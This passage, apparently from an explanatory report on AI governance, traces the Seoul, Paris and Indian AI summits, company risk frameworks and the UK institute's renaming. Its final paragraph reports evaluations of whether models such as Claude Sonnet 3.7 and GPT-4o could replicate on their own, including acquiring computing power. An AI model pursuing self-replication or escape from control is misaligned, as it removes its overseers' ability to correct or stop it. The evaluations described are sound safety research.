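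In Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Chin and colleagues list several company policies that now address loss of control or a similar risk, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and the South Korean company NAVER. The policy of Elon Musk's company xAI divides the main risks into malicious use and loss of control, almost exactly as the scope paper had.

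The French government changed the focus when it hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The closing statement was about making AI inclusive and sustainable, with attention to access, jobs and energy. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain and the United States did not sign the statement, and the British government said it did not do enough to address national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the risks of advanced AI. Unions and campaigners had also called Bletchley a missed opportunity, but they thought it had paid those risks too much attention.

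India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026 and emphasized development and wider access to AI. The new edition of the scientific report came out the same month, so governments had an up-to-date account of loss of control even though it was no longer a main subject of the meetings.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In *Our Research Agenda*, the institute likewise justifies its work on the grounds that AI brings "serious security risks". The change narrowed the institute's remit by dropping bias, which had been the critics' main concern in 2023.

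The UK's AI Safety Institute continued to study loss of control after it was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, although the topic fits awkwardly under security, which usually implies an enemy. That year it published tests of the skills a model would need to replicate on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces the results for two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both did well at tasks related to getting computing power but were less consistent at the rest. Models could not yet reliably complete some steps, such as proving their identity to a cloud provider.
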